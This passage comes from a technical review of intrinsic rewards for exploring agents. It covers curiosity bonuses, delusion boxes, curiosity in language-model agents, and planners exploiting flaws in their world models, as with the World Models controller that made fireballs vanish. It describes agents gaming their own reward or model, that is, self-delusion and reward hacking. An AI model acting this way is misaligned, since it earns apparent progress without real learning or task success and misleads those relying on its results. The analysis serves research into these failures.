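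The rewards fall into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards, as the term is used here, favour rarely visited situations, which is not the same as rewarding improbable observations. Competency rewards favour situations where the agent's choices have clearly distinguishable results.

Curiosity rewards did best as a group, and the choice between surprise and information gain made little difference. Across nine settings, the average gain was 17.7% for plain prediction error, 19.8% for ensemble disagreement and 20.1% for RND. Two more elaborate ensemble methods reached 18.0% and 10.7%. In Craftax, plain prediction error was among the best rewards for performance before any practice on the task.

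This agrees with the theory. In a deterministic world the Shannon and KL agents expect the same utility from every action, and most benchmark tasks contain little noise worth pursuing. The results do not show that prediction error would remain competitive with a noisy television in the environment.

One entropy reward, Proto-RL, had an average gain of 25.8%, higher than any of these curiosity rewards. Never Give Up, a curiosity reward that multiplies RND's bonus by a measure of novelty within the current episode, reached 23.8%. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. Neither part of this reward measures information gain, which the ideal information seeker maximizes, so an agent can build a useful model without copying that objective exactly.

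As a precaution relevant to self-delusion, Keller and colleagues prevented the network that computes the intrinsic reward from directly changing the world model's internal representation. Otherwise, training might make the representation more surprising instead of leading the agent to surprising things. The reward still influences the model through the experiences the agent collects. The agent also learns to explore using futures its model predicts, so it depends on those predictions being accurate.

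### What if the agent could design the pictures?

In the tests by Burda and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Bhaskara and Wang, the agents could approach noise, avoid it or switch it on, but they could not choose what they saw. An agent that resists random pictures may not resist a box that runs a program the agent chooses, because it could use the box to show itself something learnable.

Suppose the box displays a fixed picture of 1,000 random pixels until the agent's network has learned it, and then switches to another. The network's squared error starts at about 250, falls towards zero, and returns to 250 with each new picture. Learning-progress methods would reward the agent for each fall in error. The members of an ensemble would disagree about each new picture until they had learned it, and a critic trained on earlier pictures that became predictable would predict that the next one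 would too. All these methods would correctly treat the uncertainty as removable. The box could keep supplying pictures that are easy to learn even if the outside world ran out of easy things to learn.

The ideal agent gains nothing from this because it can predict the picture from the program. A neural agent could also predict the picture if its network received the program as an input and had learned what such programs do. The network would only have to copy the pixels if the program listed them, but it could face the same problem as with the hashes if the program computed them.

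Rewarding control would make the problem worse. Mantiuk and colleagues found that adding empowerment to information gain kept their simple agent away from the ice while it still explored most of the grid. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. Their agent has three actions, so its empowerment over one step is at most 1.58 bits, and slippery ice reduces it. A box that can print any of 256 patterns on command offers 8 bits, so the same reward that protects the agent from noise would draw it towards observations it produces itself.

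Savinov and colleagues' distance test might help here, since everything the box can show is one step away. It would also discourage the agent from using the box for good purposes, such as decrypting a report. These predictions follow from the formulas, and a straightforward experiment could test them. It would use the maze in which the idle action brings up a photograph, and let the agent choose the photograph or draw it.

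### Curiosity in language-model agents

Many language-model agents can already write a program, run it and read the result, but Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that these agents are mostly not curious in the relevant sense. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so sampling more varied answers, searching through several lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes what the model receives or how it chooses its words, but not how it predicts.

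They call an agent "curious" only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions through what it observes, choose actions partly for the improvement it expects, and retain what it has learned after the original observations have left its context (the limited text that the model can take into account). For open-ended curiosity, they also require the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

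The first condition excludes the common practice of training a language model with a "curiosity" bonus for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's response is under its own predictions. This bonus is close to a Shannon reward computed on the agent's own words instead of its observations. The model can earn it by writing something unusual, even if it has found nothing out. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such bonuses can be useful, for example by widening a search, but do not consider the result curiosity.

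One objection is that language models do learn within a conversation. Their predictions often improve as observations accumulate in the context, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the model does not usually choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text drops out of the context.

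Some systems come closer. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them from what it observes, and explores where they predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues report that prediction error was its most successful reward, and that learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. A theoretically better reward can evidently lose to a simpler one when it is poorly estimated. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change.

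The conditions do not rule out self-delusion, however. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the output is a response from its environment, even though the agent determined that output. A script that prints random numbers would fail the test because predictions of them cannot improve, but one that prints a learnable pattern could meet all the conditions. The fifth condition also allows agents to design their own environments. This fits the view of Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the paper, that a pattern's origin does not matter.

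Amayuelas and colleagues suggest checking for learning by measuring whether an agent gets better at predicting responses it has not seen. To detect self-delusion, a tester could take those responses only from parts of the environment that the agent did not write. An agent focused on its own scripts would show little improvement on this test, even if it recorded a lot of progress by its own measure.

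## Can an agent be misled by errors in the model it plans with?

An agent that plans with an imperfect model tends to choose actions the model overrates, because it compares many options and picks the one that looks best. A curious agent has some protection, since trying an overrated action usually produces data that reveal the error. This protection fails if the agent learns from imagined experience, pursues situations it can never reach, or forgets what it has learned.

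### Choosing the best of many estimates

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, none of which would teach it anything. Its estimates of their information gain are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the agent expects to gain about 0.25 bits from a plan that would teach it nothing.

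Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that it biases the estimate for the selected option upward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates how this leads to bad choices. An agent can stop with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but the agent may enter because some actions have looked good by chance.

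The same can happen when the agent has something real to learn. If a further plan is worth 0.2 bits and the agent's estimate of it has the same kind of error, at least one of the 100 worthless plans will still look better about 68% of the time.

The overestimate grows as the agent compares more action sequences. The AIXIjs agents could choose among 15,625 sequences of six actions. If each sequence had an independent error of the same size, the best-looking one would appear to be worth about 0.40 bits. Sequences that begin with the same actions share some of their errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

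The remedy depends on where the errors come from. If the agent ran too few simulations, it can estimate the winning plan's value again with new ones, and the second estimate will average zero. If the model itself is wrong, new simulations will repeat the error.

A delusion box adds many options, and a bounded agent may have to estimate the value of each one. Suppose it compares 100 plans for exploring the world with 10,000 programs for the box, and all of them are worthless. Because of errors in its estimates, the highest-rated program will appear to be worth about 0.39 bits and the highest-rated plan about 0.25. The agent would then usually choose the box because the box offers more options.

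### A policy that worked only inside the model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of an agent exploiting its own model. The agent played *Take Cover*, a scenario based on the game *Doom* in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

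Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model by repeatedly varying the controller and favouring the variants that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the model's monsters from firing during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such tricks were easy to find because the controller could see the model's internal state, like a player who can read the game's memory.

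The model assigns probabilities to what might happen next and picks one possibility at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random this choice is. The table shows average survival times with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
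| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost the full time inside the model but did no better than random movement in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy would score well. The gap therefore comes mainly from the model being too easy, and the vanishing fireballs are better evidence that the agent exploited the model's errors. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and what the agent learned there transferred best.

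This agent sought survival, not knowledge. An information seeker with the low-temperature model might not have watched the real monsters, because it would have expected to learn little from monsters that never fire. A higher temperature could also mislead an entropy seeker, because the added randomness would make the imagined future look more rewarding.

### How common is model exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. The paper proves that exploitability is nearly unavoidable when an agent can freely adjust the probability of each action. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies correctly and cases where all policies are equally good. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

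Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also derives how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probability for any next event is off by at most δ. The model and the world will then never disagree about two policies by more than ε each, provided the agent's effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With a model a hundred times more accurate, it is 101 steps. These results assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state and the action, whereas information gain also depends on the agent's beliefs. Treating the beliefs as part of the state would make the number of states infinite, a case the paper leaves for future work.

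How much an agent exploits errors in its model depends partly on how it searches for plans. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared two planners that used the same model to reach a goal in a maze. One repeatedly calculated which small changes to its actions would bring the predicted end point closer to the goal, and made them. Its plans kept improving inside the model but not in the simulator that served as the real world. The other planner sampled many action sequences and concentrated on the ones that scored highest in the model. Although it also selected for high scores, it showed practically no gap between model and simulator.

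Modern video models have similar problems. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot controllers inside a model that generates video of the results of the robot's actions. Such a model may show the robot grasping an object that the real robot would miss, and training then rewards the controller for the false success.

In simulated tasks, a controller that had learned from one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. Further training with an earlier method, which treated the imagined video as accurate, raised this to 50.9% but left success on the longest tasks at 13.8%. Jiang and colleagues reached 69.5% overall and 35.8% on the longest tasks. They used a better video model, started some imagined attempts close to the decisive moment, and retrained the video model on 1,000 new attempts by the improved controller. These comparisons don't show how much each change contributed.

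Both methods did better than training directly on the same number of attempts outside the model, which reached 44.6%. A flawed model can therefore still be useful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It says this is probably because the planning horizon is short and the agent makes a new plan at every step.

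### Targets that no plan can reach

Some agents plan by imagining a useful situation and then trying to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when that situation is impossible. In one of their test worlds, an agent crosses a grid with lava to collect a sword and a shield, then fights a monster. The agent cannot put down an item after picking it up.

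About 3% of the targets the agent's network proposed could never occur in the game, such as a grid without the agent in it. Another 5% or so could occur, but not from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent that already had the sword might aim for a situation in which it did not.

These percentages are low, but a single unreachable target can spoil a whole plan. If 8% of targets are unreachable, a chain of five random targets contains at least one about 34% of the time. A planner may pick unreachable targets more often than chance because they can look like shortcuts. LEAP, one of the agents, plans in chains like these, and it failed so often on a 12 by 12 grid that Zhao and colleagues studied it on an 8 by 8 grid instead.

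The agents do not learn to avoid such targets because they usually train only on situations they have actually experienced. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second network, which estimates the number of steps D from the current situation s to a target. It also trains on targets that the first network has made up and on situations from other episodes. After each step to a new situation s′, the estimate changes according to

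D(s, target) ← 1 + D(s′, target),

where D is zero once the agent has reached the target. For an unreachable target, the estimate never meets a zero and keeps rising until the planner rejects the target. Across 20 runs per experiment, the agents with this addition chose far fewer impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar grids.

### Does a curious agent correct its own errors?

These agents were all pursuing a task. An agent that tries to survive and exploits a fault in its model gets killed in the real game, whereas a curious agent that visits a place where its model is wrong gets the data it needs to improve the model. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested encouraging such visits by rewarding the agent in the real environment for its model's prediction errors.

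About 31 of the 100 worthless plans, for example, will look worth more than 0.05 bits. If a single attempt reveals what a plan is worth, an agent that ignores anything below 0.05 bits will waste about 31 attempts and then stop. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as R-Max, send the agent to places it knows little about for a similar reason. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the agent has no reason to try plans that look worthless.

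However, the agent has to test its plans in the real world. Suppose an agent has the earlier coin, with a nine-to-one bias in an unknown direction. It imagines a flip by drawing from its own mixture, then updates its beliefs as if the flip had happened. After many imagined flips, it is practically certain which way the coin is biased, but it is wrong half the time because it has never seen a real flip. The agents in AIXIjs avoided this by restoring their original beliefs after every simulation. A neural agent that trained its ensemble on imagined observations could make a similar mistake, since the networks might come to agree without any new evidence.

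More commonly, an agent trains its policy on imagined experience but updates its model only from real data. It may then exploit the same model error for thousands of imagined steps before it acts again. If all its data were recorded earlier, as in offline reinforcement learning, nothing corrects the error. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends collecting new real data and testing the policy independently of the model.

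Retraining the model on real data may not be enough either. Agrawal and colleagues ran their planner's faulty plans in the simulator, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the results. This did not improve the planner that followed the model's gradients. That planner did improve when they trained the model on inputs changed slightly to make its errors as large as possible. It then did at least as well as the sampling planner in a tenth of the time. Their agent was not curious, but the result suggests that correcting the errors a planner has found can leave others nearby for it to find.

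It is also hard for an agent to learn from experience that a target is unreachable. Suppose a curious agent imagines a room behind a wall and expects to learn 5 bits there. It walks to the wall and finds no door. It has learned something about the wall but nothing about the room, so it may still expect 5 bits and try another side. An ideal information seeker would multiply the 5 bits by its probability of getting in, which would fall with each failure. A neural agent needs something like Zhao and colleagues' second network to do this, and they did not test that network with a curiosity reward.

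Finally, the model may be too small to hold all the corrections. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on in one room and off in another, and the agent's model can store only one rule for switches. Each time the agent changes rooms, it makes an error and corrects the rule, which makes the rule wrong for the other room. A learning-progress reward would encourage it to walk back and forth forever.

### Forgetting makes old facts new

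Even a model with enough capacity may lose old knowledge when it trains on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The agent can then earn a curiosity reward for learning the same facts again.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found that in *Jamesbond*, an Atari game in which the player can't go back, the RND reward for the opening picture increased during training, even though every episode begins with that same picture. As the agent improved, it survived longer and saw many other scenes before the next episode began.

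They tested this explanation in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent moved at random and could not return to its starting position until the grid was reset. When resets came every 200 steps, the reward for the starting position kept falling. The reward rose when there were no resets or when episodes gradually got longer.

Hwang and colleagues measured how forgetting affects performance using a simpler reward, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen an observation. They made the agent forget by multiplying all its counts by a constant at each iteration. In a series of connected rooms, the agent scored 0.6 without forgetting and almost nothing with a constant of 0.999. At that rate, the count for an observation seen 100 times falls to 1 after about 4,600 iterations without another visit, which raises its reward from 0.1 to 1.

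Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the world into parts and store a separate curiosity network for each. When the agent meets something very surprising, it saves the current network and starts a new one. It retrieves an old network when it returns to a similar scene. This method reduced forgetting and improved scores in Atari games with varied scenery.

Other results suggest that forgetting depends heavily on how an agent stores its experience. *Never Forget* (2019) reports that an agent with Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error reward suddenly became more curious after 10 million steps in a *Doom* environment, while its performance fell. But *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) found no sign of forgetting in Plan2Explore, which stores its past observations and keeps training on them. The researchers introduced an object after 500,000 steps and removed it a million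 steps later, and the model still predicted the object well. When they deleted the stored observations, the model's errors rose sharply.

The KL utility counts forgetting as a loss, so an agent that forgets and relearns a one-bit fact 100 times never gains more than 1 bit in total. A reward that counts only the improvements would give it 100 bits.

An agent with such a reward and a delusion box could keep earning rewards by alternating between only two pictures, if learning one made it forget the other. This would be self-delusion if the pictures earned more reward than the world did.

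### Caution and curiosity pull in opposite directions

Most remedies for model exploitation make an agent trust its model less. For example, MBPO, a method from 2019, simulates only a few steps at a time, starting from situations that really occurred, so that small errors have less time to accumulate. Like the six-step horizon in AIXIjs, these short simulations can make an information-seeking agent overlook what lies further ahead.

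Short imagined futures can also cause errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent whose value estimates grew out of control even though its model was exactly right. The agent imagined 10 steps at a time in a task that lasted 30. It never updated the values of situations it reached only on the last imagined step, but it used those values to calculate all the others. Correcting only the neglected values solved the problem.

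Another approach is to estimate how reliable each imagined future is. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to detect implausible video and reduces its influence on a robot controller. This improved results on simulated tasks. However, the network learns from signs of error that the researchers chose by hand, and they acknowledge it may miss other kinds of error.

The usual signal of unreliability is uncertainty, often measured by the disagreement within an ensemble. MOPO subtracts this uncertainty from the reward:

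adjusted reward = r − λ × u,

where r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty about the result of an action and λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL goes further and treats very uncertain actions as if they ended the task badly. According to *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), such methods share the principle that an agent should not treat all of its model's predictions as equally reliable. But as *UBP2* (2026) points out, other methods use uncertainty as a bonus for exploration.

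If a purely curious agent is rewarded for disagreement, its reward is already u, so subtracting the penalty λ × u leaves (1 − λ) × u. If λ is 0.5, every reward is half as large and the agent makes the same choices as before. If λ is 2, the agent prefers whatever it is most certain about. A delusion box that prints zeros would then be ideal, as it is for Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent.

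The agent could instead penalise uncertain estimates of information gain. In the example with 100 worthless plans, subtracting 0.25 bits from every estimate would bring the best-looking one down to about zero. But a plan truly worth 0.2 bits would then appear to be worth −0.05 bits on average. The agent can calculate with certainty that a box printing zeros is worth nothing, so it would not penalise the box and would usually prefer it to the useful plan.

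A more promising solution is to keep the two attitudes apart. *Beyond Conservatism* uses a cautious policy to perform the task and explores separately to improve the model. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines both attitudes in one agent by applying them to different quantities. The agent seeks uncertainty about how the world works, but it considers only policies whose safety costs stay below a limit under every model it finds plausible. As it learns more, it can confirm that more policies are safe. *ActSafe* proves that the agent stays within the limit with high probability while it explores, assuming smooth dynamics, well-calibrated uncertainty, a known cost function and at least one policy that is safe from the start.

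A designer could try to protect an information seeker in the same way by penalising fabricated observations. The agent would then be optimistic about how much it might learn and pessimistic about whether its observations would be real. But the designer would need a reliable way to recognise fabricated observations. ActSafe's guarantee does not provide one, because it assumes that the agent always sees the true state of the world.
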